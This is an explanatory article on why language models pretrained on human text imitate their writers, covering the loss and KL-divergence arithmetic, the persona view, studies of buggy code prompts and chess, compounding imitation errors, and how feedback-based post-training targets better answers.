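# Why language models trained only on text imitate people, and how feedback trains them towards good answers

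## Predicting text and answering questions

A language model is a computer program that computes how likely each possible continuation of a passage is. To produce new text, software picks a likely continuation, adds it to the passage and runs the model again. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models. Developers first train these models to predict an enormous body of text, most of it written by people, and then train them further to act as assistants that answer questions and follow instructions. Most of the models' abilities come from the prediction stage. But that stage trains a model to produce the text that would probably come next, which often isn't a good answer, so much of the later training is meant to improve its answers.

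### The stages of training

Models read and write in tokens. A token is a word or part of a word. A short common word is usually one token, and a long or rare word splits into several. At each position in a text, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The model writes a page by repeating this operation several hundred times.

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of training. The model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, start out random. The training software shows the model a passage, compares its probabilities for the next token with the token that actually follows, and adjusts the parameters to make that token slightly more probable. It repeats this across web pages, books, computer code and other documents. Nathan Lambert (2026) writes in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*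 that pretraining usually uses 5 to more than 50 trillion tokens, and that laboratories gather and filter ten to twenty times as much text as they use.

The model picks up facts and skills at this stage because predicting text requires them, without anyone writing them in. The University of New Mexico's *How language models are trained* (2026) explains to beginners that the parameters must hold the fact that Paris is the capital of France in some form to give "Paris" a high probability after "The capital of France is". Something similar is true of predicting the next step of an argument or the next line of a program. This is why a model trained only to predict text can translate, summarise and write code.

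A model that has had only pretraining is called a base model. Few developers publish exactly what went into theirs, but the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, does. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of training for a family of models. The larger model has 32 billion parameters and was first trained on about 5.5 trillion tokens of general text. Next came midtraining, on data chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering (100 billion tokens per run), and then another 100 billion tokens to extend the length of text the model can handle. These stages took about 47 days on a cluster of up to 1,024 graphics processors, and everything after them took about nine days.

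Midtraining makes the definition of a base model slightly less clear. It still trains the model to predict the next token, and Ettinger and colleagues call the result a base model, but they deliberately include instructions and worked reasoning in the data to prepare the model for later training. So a recent base model has already seen many questions with proper answers, and it behaves more like an assistant than a base model from 2020 did.

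Developers usually train the model next on demonstrations, which are example answers for it to reproduce. For some years, most developers followed the pattern of InstructGPT, the assistant version of OpenAI's base model GPT-3. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors, who wrote the answers they wanted the model to give. The roughly 13,000 prompts came from OpenAI's customers and the contractors themselves. Collections have grown since then, and Lambert gives a figure of roughly a million examples for Tülu 3, an open model from 2024. Some demonstrations are now synthetic rather than written by people, including ones for Olmo 3 that contain long passages of reasoning.

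Training on demonstrations is called supervised fine-tuning. The objective is still to predict the next token, as in pretraining, but the model now trains on questions followed by careful answers in a fixed layout, instead of whatever is on the web. After enough of these examples, a careful answer becomes the most probable continuation of a question in that layout, so the model produces one.

Post-training is all the training that turns a base model into an assistant, including supervised fine-tuning. Ettinger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 Think, the version that reasons at length before it answers, first on demonstrations, then on pairs of answers in which one was better than the other, and finally with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more probable.

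### One prompt, two models

Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) illustrates what post-training changes by comparing two models' responses to the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". One model is Llama 3.1 405B Base, a base model from Meta with 405 billion parameters. The other is Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute made by post-training that base model.

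The base model's continuation begins "George W. Bush, the governor of Florida in 2006 was Jeb Bush". It goes on to John McCain's seat in the Senate, an executive order on faith-based organisations, a deadline in a law on internet gambling, and a treaty on plant breeders' rights, followed by the opening of an encyclopaedia entry on the year 2009. Tülu 3's response names George W. Bush as the president in 2006, gives the dates of his two terms, and ends there.

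The first output is a reasonable prediction, even though most people would call it a mess and the second an answer. Phrases like the one in the prompt appear on the web in timelines, trivia lists and articles about a particular year, where the president's name is followed by more facts of the same sort. Stopping after "George W. Bush" would mean predicting that the document ends there, and few documents do. Each new sentence also becomes part of the text that the model has to continue, so once the output starts to look like a list of fragments about American politics, more fragments are the best guess.

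The natural next words after an unfinished sentence can answer a question, but the natural text after an instruction may not be a response to it. In a well-known example from OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the prompt asks for an explanation of the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. GPT-3 continued with four similar requests, starting with "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old" and going on to relativity, the big bang and evolution. InstructGPT replied that people went to the moon, took pictures and sent them back to earth. Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI at the time, explained in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that GPT-3 was trying to guess the pattern as if the prompt were text on a random webpage. A request for an explanation, with no explanation beside it, looks like an item from a list of exercises,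 and the text that follows such an item is very often another exercise.

OpenAI chose that example to present a new product, so it may not have been typical, but the same behaviour is easy to find in much newer models. The University of New Mexico course gave the prompt "List three causes of World War I." to Ministral 3 8B Base, a small base model that the French company Mistral AI released in December 2025. The output was a page from a homework-help site, with user names, account numbers and the time of the last update, but no causes of the war. The software was set to choose the most probable token almost always, so this was not a rare random result. The course comments that the base model "isn't broken", because it continued a piece of text, as it was trained to do.

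### What a model can do, what it is trained to produce, what people want

The homework page doesn't show that the model lacks information about the First World War. Llama 3.1 can plainly name the president in 2006, since it gave the name first and then obscured it with more text. Base models can do much more than they show when someone types a question. Ouyang and colleagues report that GPT-3 could summarise code and answer questions about it, but needed more careful prompting than InstructGPT. The usual method was to write the start of a document in which a good answer would naturally come next, such as several questions with their answers, followed by the new question.

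Some evidence suggests how much ability lies unused in this way. Lambert cites two versions of OLMoE, a small open model from the Allen Institute, that differed only in their post-training. The first averaged 35 on common benchmarks and the second averaged 48. OpenAI likewise argued in 2022 that InstructGPT's training "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, since it used less than 2% of the computing power and data used in pretraining. But reinforcement learning now takes a growing share of the computing power that goes into leading models, and Lambert, who long favoured the unlocking view, thinks it will probably hold only for lighter post-training.

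What a model is trained to produce depends on its training objective, the quantity that training raises or lowers. Training a base model raises the probability it gives to the actual next token in human text. Supervised fine-tuning does the same for the next token in a demonstration. Neither objective measures whether a statement is true, so truth affects the result only to the extent that the people who wrote the texts got things right.

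The intended goal is what people want from the answer, such as truth and usefulness, as opposed to resemblance to human text. People state part of this goal explicitly, for example when they ask for an explanation of the moon landing in a few sentences for a six-year-old. They usually leave unstated that the explanation should be correct. Ouyang and colleagues count truthfulness and the avoidance of bias and harm among these implicit intentions. The intended goal can also differ between the company that builds a model and the people who use it, or between one user and another. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their method fitted GPT-3 to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and themselves, and do not claim that these preferences represent human values in general.

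### The mismatch

Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning both train a model to give high probability to text that resembles its examples, most of them human writing. The people who build and use the model want true and useful answers, and these two aims coincide only where the examples are themselves true, useful and to the point. The best-known early statement of this problem is *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), from a team at OpenAI that trained models to summarise Reddit posts. It described a misalignment between "maximizing the likelihood of human-written text" and generating outputs that people judge to be good, and traced it to several causes. The accompanying blog post, OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, said that people usually want a good answer from a model rather than an imitation of human writers. The criticism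 applied to supervised fine-tuning as well as to training on raw web text. The team's demonstrations were summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts, and a model that reproduces those faithfully also reproduces the careless ones. Better examples reduce the problem, but the model is still trained to imitate them. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues made the same point about pretraining, contrasting its objective of predicting the next token on a webpage with following the user's instructions "helpfully and safely".

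The OpenAI post named two harms that a predictor of human text may cause even when its writing is fluent. First, it may make up facts when it is unsure. An invented fact here is a specific, plausible and false statement that the model did not copy from any source, such as a date of birth, a court case or the title of a book that does not exist. The model is likely to produce a date where a human writer would put one, whether or not its parameters hold the right date. The second harm is social bias. People have written a great deal that stereotypes or demeans others, and a model that predicts human writing well will predict that part too. A model tends to invent facts where it lacks information about the world, but it can reproduce bias because it has good information about how people write, so there is no reason to expect a remedy for one to work equally well on the other.

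The OpenAI team proposed feedback as the remedy, meaning that the model writes its own answer, rather than copying a demonstration, and the answer is then judged. For example, a person might read two of the model's summaries and mark the better one, even if they could not write one as good as either. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the best-known method of this kind, uses many such comparisons to train the model towards answers that people prefer. Despite the method's name, the feedback need not come from people. Lambert notes that much of the feedback in use today comes from other models, and in mathematics and programming, answers can often be checked automatically by comparing the final result with the known one or by running the code against tests.

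Feedback changes what the model is trained towards, because it can reward a good answer that few people would have written and penalise a bad one that thousands of people have written. How much this helps depends on the judge, because a person who cannot tell an invented date from a real one will approve of both.

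## How training on human text produces an imitator

### The quantity that training lowers

Pretraining lowers the loss, which for each token of a training passage is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token. With logarithms to base 2, a probability of one half gives a loss of 1 bit, a probability of one quarter gives 2 bits, and the loss grows without limit as the probability falls towards zero. The probability of a longer stretch of text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the losses on its tokens add up to its total loss. The same reasoning therefore works for whole answers as for single tokens.

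Let p(x) be the share of cases in which people continue a given text with x, and let q(x) be the probability that the model gives to x. The average loss over human text, known as the cross-entropy, is

L(q) = −Σ p(x) log q(x)

where the sum runs over every possible continuation. Adding and subtracting Σ p(x) log p(x) splits it into two parts:

L(q) = −Σ p(x) log p(x) + Σ p(x) log [p(x) / q(x)] = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

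H(p) is the entropy of the human text. It measures how unpredictable people's writing would be even to someone who knew exactly how often they write each thing, and changing the model doesn't affect it. KL(p‖q), the KL divergence, measures how far the model's distribution is from people's. It equals −Σ p(x) ln [q(x) / p(x)] (the base of the logarithm only changes the unit). Because ln z is at most z − 1, with equality only at z = 1, Σ p(x) ln [q(x) / p(x)] is at most Σ q(x) − Σ p(x), which is zero when both sets of probabilities add up to 1. The KL divergence is therefore never negative, and it is zero only when q equals p everywhere. So the loss is lowest when the model gives each continuation exactly the probability it has in human text.

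This derivation does not depend on whether the text is true, so a false sentence that many people write has a higher p than a true one that nobody writes. Developers can change p by filtering out unreliable pages or adding text written by other models, and the model then learns to match the new distribution. In supervised fine-tuning, p is the distribution of the demonstrations.

No real model reaches the minimum. Most prompts appear in the training text once or never, so the model has to use similar passages to estimate what people would write, and it makes mistakes. The derivation shows which way training pushes a model, but the model's size and training data limit how far it gets.

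### A question that most writers get wrong

Suppose that of the people who write an answer to some question, 50% give a common misconception, 30% give the right answer and 20% say that they do not know. Three possible models would have these average losses on the question:

| Model | Misconception | Right answer | "I don't know" | Average loss in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the writers | 50% | 30% | 20% | 1.49 |
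| Gives all three an equal chance | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.58 |
| Nearly always right | 5% | 90% | 5% | 3.07 |

The model that is nearly always right has about twice the loss of the model that matches the writers, and a higher loss than a model that treats the three answers as equally likely. Training the nearly-always-right model further would lower the probability it gives the right answer from 90% towards 30%. A model that was certain of the right answer would have infinite loss, because it would give zero probability to what 70% of people wrote.

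When software samples from the model that matches the writers, it produces the misconception 50% of the time and the right answer 30% of the time. Most software also has a temperature setting, which controls how strongly it favors likely tokens. For a temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. In this example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the misconception from 50% to about 66% and lowers the right answer from 30% to about 24%. Near a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most likely answer, which here is the misconception. Choosing this model's most likely answer doesn't give the user the truth, because the model's probabilities reflect how often people write each answer.

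### Text as a mixture of writers

The 50% in that example is an average over everyone who answers the question, but a prompt usually contains some information about who is writing. Spelling, vocabulary, layout and earlier claims all change what is likely to come next, so a model that uses them predicts better. The probability of an answer is then the average of the probabilities that each kind of writer would give it, weighted by how likely each kind is to have written the prompt. Nobody programs this calculation into the model, but approximating it lowers the loss.

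Suppose all writers are either careful and right 90% of the time, or careless and right 40% of the time. If an ordinary prompt has a 0.3 chance of coming from a careless writer, a perfect predictor is right 75% of the time (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4). If the prompt is sloppy and that chance rises to 0.8, accuracy falls to 50% (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4), even though the model's knowledge is the same. The rise from 0.3 to 0.8 multiplies the odds of a careless writer by about nine. Three independent slips in the prompt are enough to cause it if each is slightly more than twice as common in careless writing as in careful writing.

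The model's own earlier output affects its later answers in the same way a prompt does. After the ordinary prompt, one wrong answer raises the chance that the writer is careless from 30% to 72%, and lowers the chance that the next answer is right from 75% to 54%. One right answer instead raises the chance that the next is right from 75% to 82%. So an early mistake makes later ones more likely, even when the questions are unrelated.

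This arithmetic describes a perfect predictor, and a real network might not learn anything so orderly. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Jacob Andreas (2022) tested the idea on a miniature encyclopaedia with three kinds of author. A-type authors believed one set of statements, B-type authors a different set, and O-type authors both sets, including the contradictions. Each of the 10,000 articles listed ten statements that its single author believed. Andreas trained a small neural network to predict the text, without labels showing who wrote each article.

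The encyclopaedia as a whole contradicted itself, but the network's articles were mostly consistent in the way the originals were. Of these articles, 31% fitted an A-type author, 33% a B-type author and 36% only an O-type author. From the network's internal state at the fifth token, Andreas could identify the author of a new article with 98% accuracy. When he set the network's starting state to the average state for A-type articles, it produced A-type statements 89% of the time. This second result is evidence that the network used the author's type as well as encoding it.

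Andreas argues that full-sized language models do something similar, though less reliably. While predicting text, they sometimes form partial representations of the writer's beliefs, desires and intentions, and these representations affect what the models write next. To continue plausibly after producing the words "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that", a model must estimate what else a person with this odd belief would think. One of his examples is a network that Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 on 82 million Amazon reviews. A single unit tracked whether the reviewer liked the product, and fixing that unit at a high or low value made the network write favourable or unfavourable reviews.

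Andreas also cites an experiment by Lin, Hilton and Evans on questions chosen so that the most frequent answer on the internet is wrong. With a standard prompt, a model answered truthfully about 38% of the time. When the prompt attributed the answers to a "Professor Smith" who had thought carefully, the figure rose to 58%, and after a prompt full of conspiracy theories it fell below 20%. None of the prompts contained information about the test questions, so the model had more correct information than its ordinary answers showed, and how much of it the model used depended on the writer described in the prompt. But even with the professor prompt, the model was wrong 42% of the time. Andreas gives other examples of failure, such as a GPT-3 passage whose narrator says she never ate grilled cheese before her mother died and also says she ate it throughout her childhood because her mother made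 it. No coherent writer would produce that, so the model must have either represented the writer poorly or failed to use its representation.

A persona is a character or kind of writer whose text a model can produce. Some AI safety researchers compare the model to the laws of physics. They describe it as a simulator, a general rule for how any text continues, and the personas as what that rule produces. On this view, a wrong answer from one persona doesn't show that the model couldn't produce the right one under another prompt, just as a student's failing an exam doesn't show that the laws of physics lack the course material. It would also be a mistake to treat a persona's beliefs or aims as the model's, since the model can write a convincing argument for either side of a dispute. Andreas makes a similar point about his encyclopaedia network, which had no consistent beliefs of its own but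 could act like an author who did. The persona selection model, a later theory about what post-training does, starts from this picture.

### Buggy code as a test

Computer code is good for testing whether a sloppy prompt lowers the quality of a model's output, because researchers can run the code to check whether it works. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) ran such a test at OpenAI in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. They used Codex, a family of GPT models that they had further trained on 159 gigabytes of public Python code. They wrote a subtly buggy solution to each of 30 short programming problems. The buggy programs usually ran without an error message but gave wrong results. One was supposed to list the planets between two given planets, but it worked only if the user named the planet nearer the sun first.

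The researchers then gave Codex 158 problems to solve. They put three example solutions to other problems before each one, either all correct or all buggy, and also ran the test with no examples. Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples than after the correct ones, and the gap was wider for larger models. It also did significantly worse with no examples than with correct ones. In some prompts, the researchers added an instruction to write correct code even if the earlier code contained bugs, but this helped only a little.

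Codex wrote better code after correct examples, so its failures after buggy ones weren't simply a lack of skill. Chen and colleagues had expected that a model trained to continue code would complete confused code with more confused code. They thought it unlikely that the buggy examples hurt performance much just by being unusual, because public code is full of such mistakes. The effect of model size also fits the mixture-of-writers explanation. A larger model predicts better, so it should be better at recognising careless code and continuing it in the same style.

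The effect can also help the user. *Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs* (2023) found that good comments in the surrounding code (programmers' notes explaining what they are doing) led Codex to produce fewer simple bugs.

Later experiments support parts of this account, but none repeats the Codex test exactly. *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) put the bug in the unfinished function that the model had to complete. The share of problems solved fell from between 41.1% and 54.9% to between 0.5% and 3.1%, depending on the model. But the bug also made the task harder, because the model had to notice it and work around it. In the Codex test, the bugs were in other, finished functions, so they didn't make the new problem harder.

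*LLMs are Bug Replicators* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 546 real bugs from the histories of Java projects. The researchers gave each model the code leading up to each faulty line, then compared the line it wrote next with both the original mistake and the later correction. On average, each model wrote 149 buggy lines and 151 correct ones. Of the buggy lines, 44% were identical to the original programmer's mistake, and for GPT-4o the figure was 83%. The models may have memorised the faulty versions in training, so the result is better evidence that models reproduce human errors than that they infer from the context that the programmer is careless. GPT-4o's post-training evidently hadn't removed this tendency.

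In the most recent experiment, *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) compared small code models that saw their own failed program before another attempt with models that simply started again from scratch. Seeing the failed attempt lowered scores by 6.1 percentage points. Adding a similar amount of correct code from other tasks didn't lower them, so the length of the prompt wasn't the cause. The paper attributes the loss to anchoring, meaning that the model stays too close to its first attempt. This explanation doesn't require the model to infer anything about the writer. The harm appeared in models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters but not at 7 billion, whereas in the Codex test it was greater in larger models. A better model may be able to use a failed attempt at the same problem to work out what to avoid, but the three buggy solutions in the Codex test were for unrelated problems and contained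 very little information of that kind. The Codex result on size is from 2021, and these later studies don't confirm it.

### Whether a predictor is limited to human ability

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) argues that a model trained to match human text can become more capable than the people who wrote it, because predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. He imagines a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by the two primes. The writer can pick 89 and 97, multiply them and put the product, 8,633, first. A model that reads from left to right sees 8,633 and has to find its factors to predict what comes next. No one knows a practical way to factor the products of large primes on an ordinary computer, and Yudkowsky doesn't expect language models to manage it. But a model that factors slightly better will have a slightly lower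 loss, even if it already factors far better than the writer.

Ordinary text can also be harder to predict than to write. The results section of a scientific paper reports the outcome of an experiment, which the researchers themselves may not have been able to predict. A person may spend hours on a paragraph that the model has to predict token by token, with a fixed amount of computation for each token. Even predicting a person's mistakes can take more ability than making them. Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress who is less error-prone than the man she plays, but who knows him so well that she can guess which mistakes he will make and reproduce them in her performance.

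The derivation of the loss supports Yudkowsky on this point. The model reaches the minimum only if it matches people's probabilities after every possible prompt, which no single person could do, so training keeps rewarding improvement beyond human level. But he also concludes that these models are not imitators or simulators and that they probably don't think as humans do, which is more open to dispute. A reviewer commenting on his essay called it a motte-and-bailey, an argument that defends a modest claim and then asserts a bolder one. The modest claim is that the training task is prediction, and the bolder one is about what the trained model is. The difficulty of prediction doesn't settle whether a network does it by simulating people.

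Other commenters objected to Yudkowsky's statement that the task is "harder than being an actual human". The statement seems to compare perfect performance at prediction with ordinary performance at being a person, and by that standard almost any task is harder than being human, including calculating digits of pi. Yudkowsky accepted a narrower reading, that the prediction objective keeps rewarding improvement past the human level, and his critics largely agreed. The reviewer added that the question was losing practical importance by 2024, since developers no longer trained their leading models on human text alone.

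A chess experiment shows one way a model can outperform the people it learned from. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models to predict the next character in written records of games from the website Lichess. The records contained only the moves and results, not the board or the rules. The researchers trained separate models on games between players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500. At a temperature close to zero, the models trained on the two weaker groups both played at about 1500. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not outperform those players.

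Zhang and colleagues also proved that, in a simplified setting, the low temperature is necessary. They assume that several experts contribute equally to the training data for every situation. The model with the lowest loss then reproduces the average of the experts' distributions. If software samples from it directly, its expected score is the average of the experts' scores, which can't be higher than the best expert's score. Choosing the most likely move instead works like a majority vote. Weak players often see the good move, and their blunders vary, so the good move may be more common than any single blunder. In the experiment, most of the benefit came from large improvements in a small number of positions. The model trained on the strongest group probably failed to improve on its players because their choices were less varied, which left fewer scattered errors to remove. Zhang and colleagues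 describe the gain as "just denoising of errors" and say that it is no evidence of new kinds of reasoning.

The majority vote brings the model closer to the truth only when people's mistakes are scattered. If 30% of people give the right answer to a question and the other 70% divide equally among ten different wrong answers, each wrong answer gets 7%, and a low temperature produces the right answer every time. In the earlier example, half of the writers shared the same misconception, and a low temperature removed the right answer. The loss and the sampling method are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from how people's mistakes are distributed.

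A model can become better at chess than the players it learned from, and perhaps better at factoring numbers than the people who listed them, without any change in what pretraining rewards. Suppose that half of the people who answer a question give the same wrong answer, and that a very capable model could work out that it is a misconception. The model's loss would still be lowest if it gave that answer a probability of 50%. Its extra ability would help it estimate that probability more exactly, and tell from a few words of the prompt whether a particular writer believes the misconception.

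## Why probable text and good answers come apart

The clearest case of a probable but bad answer is a common misconception, but a model that predicts human text can also go wrong on questions that most people get right. Stiennon and colleagues gave three reasons in 2020: the loss doesn't account for how much an error matters, the model has to imitate poor examples as well as good ones, and in use it continues its own text instead of the human text it continued in training. Researchers at DeepMind added in 2021 that writers often know things the model has no access to.

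### Errors that cost the same

Suppose that at one point in a biography a model splits its probability equally between "film" and "movie", and at another between the right year of birth and a wrong one, where each year is a single token. At both points, the token the writer used had a probability of one half, so the model's loss is the same: ln 2, which is about 0.69 nats, or 1 bit. Readers won't mind which word the model picks, but about half of the biographies it writes will have the wrong year.

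The two cases do differ in how far training can reduce the loss. If writers use "film" and "movie" equally often, no model can get its average loss on that choice below 0.69, whereas a model that learned the year could bring its loss on the year close to zero. Training therefore pushes the model to learn the year, but only as strongly as the reduction in loss warrants. In a passage of 500 tokens, learning the year lowers the total loss by 0.69. Slightly better guesses about commas and common words could lower it by about as much, since that takes a reduction of only 0.0014 on each of the other 499 tokens. For a network of limited size, the two improvements are equally useful in reducing the loss.

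People weigh errors differently. Stiennon and colleagues had judges rate the accuracy of summaries from 1 to 7. Under the instructions, a summary with even one small statement that was not in the original post could score at most 5, and a single substantial addition brought the score down to 4.

### Poor examples count too

The KL divergence shows why a model can't leave out careless demonstrations. Each continuation x contributes p(x) ln [p(x) / q(x)], where p(x) is the probability that people write x and q(x) is the probability the model gives it. If people sometimes write x and the model gives it almost no probability, the ratio p(x) / q(x) becomes very large, and at q(x) = 0 the divergence is infinite. Text that nobody writes contributes zero, whatever probability the model gives it. Putting probability there increases the divergence only because it leaves less for the text that people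 do write.

Suppose 10% of the answers people give to some kind of question are careless. One model gives careless answers only 0.1% of the time and good ones otherwise. Its KL divergence from people, KL(p‖q), is 0.37. Another model keeps people's ratio of careless to good answers but spends 10% of its probability on nonsense that nobody would write, and its divergence is only 0.11. Any user would choose the first model, yet it has the higher loss. The reversed divergence, KL(q‖p), averages over what the model writes instead of what people write. It favours the first model, with a value of 0.10 against infinity for the second, but pretraining and supervised fine-tuning minimise KL(p‖q).

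Demonstrations can be worse than text copied straight from the source. Researchers have often trained summarisers on articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, with the news sites' own "highlights" as the example summaries. In a study by Stiennon and colleagues, judges gave these highlights an average of 5.54 out of 7 for quality, and gave the first three sentences of each article, copied unchanged, 6.23. The copied sentences were longer, but after a correction for length they still scored slightly higher, at 5.68.

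The researchers suspected a mistake, so they reviewed the 20 of the 143 comparisons in which the judges had favoured the opening sentences by three points or more. They agreed with the judges. Thirteen of the 20 highlights left out a key point, often because the writer had assumed the reader had already seen the headline. Ten contained information that was not in the article. These were the worst cases in the sample, but a model that imitates the collection faithfully will learn to add unsupported facts about as often as the highlights do.

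### Errors that build up

During pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, the model predicts each token from a passage someone else wrote. When it answers a question, it continues a passage it has partly written itself. If it makes a mistake, the text so far may no longer resemble anything in its training data, which may make its next predictions worse.

The theory of this problem comes from robotics, where a network might learn to steer a car from recordings of a human driver. Ross and Bagnell proved the best-known result in 2010, and *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) restates it. Let ε be the probability that the imitator acts differently from the expert in the situations the expert gets into, and let the penalty at each step be at most 1. Over T steps, the imitator's expected total penalty exceeds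 the expert's by at most T²ε. This is because the imitator has a chance of about ε of straying at each step, and after that it may get every remaining step wrong. Adding up ε(T − t + 1) for each step t gives εT(T + 1)/2, which is never more than T²ε.

If ε is 0.0001, the bound allows 1 extra mistake in 100 steps and 100 in 1,000 steps, so a task ten times as long can have a hundred times as many extra mistakes. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) describes this as an inability to get back on track after a mistake. It also caps the bound at T, the number of steps, because an imitator can't make more mistakes than there are steps.

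Some tasks are this bad. Ross and colleagues cite a formula by Kääriäinen for one such sequence prediction problem. By that formula, a predictor that is wrong 1% of the time after correct input makes about 29 mistakes in 100 steps when it runs on its own output. Ross and colleagues' remedy was to let the imitator act, ask the expert what they would have done at each point the imitator reached, and add the answers to the training data. With this method, the number of mistakes grows only in proportion to T if the expert could recover from any mistake within a few steps. Using it on a language model would mean paying people to write the next word at points in the model's own drafts.

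Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, argue that the quadratic bound is often too pessimistic. Behaviour cloning is the roboticists' name for plain imitation of recorded demonstrations, which for text is supervised fine-tuning. They fix the number of demonstrations instead of the error rate per step, and they look at whole runs. The imitator and the expert do the same things until the imitator first departs from the expert, so the chance of a departure somewhere in the run is the same whichever of them is in control. Training with the logarithmic loss keeps that chance below a limit that depends on the number of demonstrations and the number of different behaviours the network could learn, but not on the length of the run. At worst, a departure ruins every step, so the expected number of mistakes grows at most in proportion to the length of the run, not to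 its square.

Language models meet two of the conditions for this proof, because they train with the logarithmic loss and use the same parameters at every position. The proof also assumes that the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, and that the network can represent the expert exactly. Human writers don't satisfy the first assumption, and there is no reason to think any present network satisfies the second. For experts whose choices vary, Foster and colleagues prove that the number of demonstrations required can again grow with the square of the length. It grows only in proportion to the length if no single choice affects the final result much. If the network can't represent the expert exactly, the conclusion depends on how one measures the misfit.

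Their experiments also gave mixed results. Networks that imitated a simulated walking robot and a player of an Atari game came about as close to their experts' performance over 500 steps as over 50. But a small language model that had to close sequences of brackets in the right order did worse as the sequences got longer. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the task itself becoming harder, which fits with the expert network needing larger weights for longer sequences. They still expect plain imitation to be unstable in some real applications, and say that existing theory is too coarse to explain when.

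For language models, then, the quadratic bound is a worst case, and we can only find out how close a real model comes to it by measuring. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) reports a test of GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model with 762 million parameters. The model generated 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens, with each token drawn from its full distribution. Holtzman and colleagues then used the same model to compute the passages' perplexity, the number of equally likely tokens that would give the same average loss. The generated text had a perplexity of 22.7, compared with 12.4 for human text. They explain that sampling picks too many unlikely tokens, and that after each one the model has difficulty returning to normal writing.

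The asymmetry of the KL divergence makes this worse. Assigning 1% of the probability to nonsense at every token raises a model's loss by only about 0.01 per token. But over 200 tokens, the model has an 87% chance of producing nonsense at least once, and it then has to continue from that nonsense.

### What the writer knew

Better prediction reduces errors of this kind, and a perfect predictor would make none. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes a different fault that remains even when prediction is perfect.

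Their simplest example has two boxes, one with a prize in it and the other with a frog. An expert who has been told where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from many recordings of this, but the recordings don't include what the expert was told. The model predicts as well as anyone could from these recordings. It gives each box a 50% chance of being the one the expert opens, and once the expert has opened a box, it predicts a prize with certainty. When the model chooses a box itself, it picks at random, because that is how it predicts the expert will choose. It then predicts with certainty that the box holds the prize, but half of the time it gets the frog. The model copies the expert's action without having the expert's knowledge, then treats its own action as evidence of where the prize is.

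In symbols, let θ be the hidden fact, a the action and o the outcome. A model that treats the action as something it has observed computes

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) P(a | θ) P(o | θ, a)

The middle factor, P(a | θ), is the evidence that the choice of action gives about the hidden fact θ. An expert's choice gives such evidence because the expert knows θ. The model doesn't know θ, so when the model chooses the action, the correct calculation leaves this factor out. Ortega and colleagues call this treating the action as an intervention.

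A second example of the mistake uses five slot machines. The best one pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert who knows which machine is best plays it 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. An imitator starts by giving each machine a 20% probability of being the best. If it plays one and wins nothing, the probability for that machine should fall to 8%. If the imitator also counts its own choice as evidence, the probability rises to 33%, so it becomes more likely to play the machine again. Ortega and colleagues simulated three such imitators for 20 rounds each. One played the same wrong machine 19 times, another played a wrong machine 14 times, and the third found the best one. Three other imitators, which treated their choices as interventions, all played the best machine in at least eight of the last ten rounds.

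For a language model, the actions are the tokens it writes, and the hidden facts are whatever the human writers knew or intended. A person who writes that a composer was born in 1847 has usually looked up the date or remembers it, so the rest of the page tends to agree with it. A model that has not learned the date still has to write one to complete the sentence, and it then continues as people do after a date they have checked. Similarly, the wrong answers discussed earlier made a predictor treat the imagined writer as careless. That inference would be sound if a person had made the mistakes, but they came from the model's own sampling.

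More recordings of the expert would not help, because the model already predicts the expert as well as anyone can without knowing where the prize is. Ortega and colleagues propose letting the model act during training and then training it on what the expert would have done at that point. Recordings alone don't show what the same expert would have done after a different action.

These examples are small calculations, and Ortega and colleagues did not measure the effect in a real language model. They expect it to be negligible when the text shows what the writer knew, and large when the text is ambiguous. If so, a model that summarises an article in its prompt should be less affected than one that answers from memory, as long as its demonstrations kept to the article. Ten of the 20 news highlights went beyond their articles, and a model trained on them would learn to state facts that only the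 journalist could have known.

### The most probable text is no better

Always choosing the most probable text, to avoid the nonsense and careless answers that drawing from the whole distribution lets in, often makes a model repeat itself. Holtzman and colleagues tested two ways of doing this with GPT-2 Large. Greedy decoding takes the most likely token at every step, while beam search keeps several candidate passages at once (16 in this test) and returns the one with the highest total probability. They found that 74% of passages from greedy decoding and 29% from beam search ended in a loop, with the same phrase at least three times in a row, compared with 0.3% of human passages. Each repetition of a phrase made another more probable. In one example, beam search continued a story about unicorns in the Andes by repeating the name of the National Autonomous University of Mexico. With 64 or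 more candidates, the most probable continuation of the story was no text at all.

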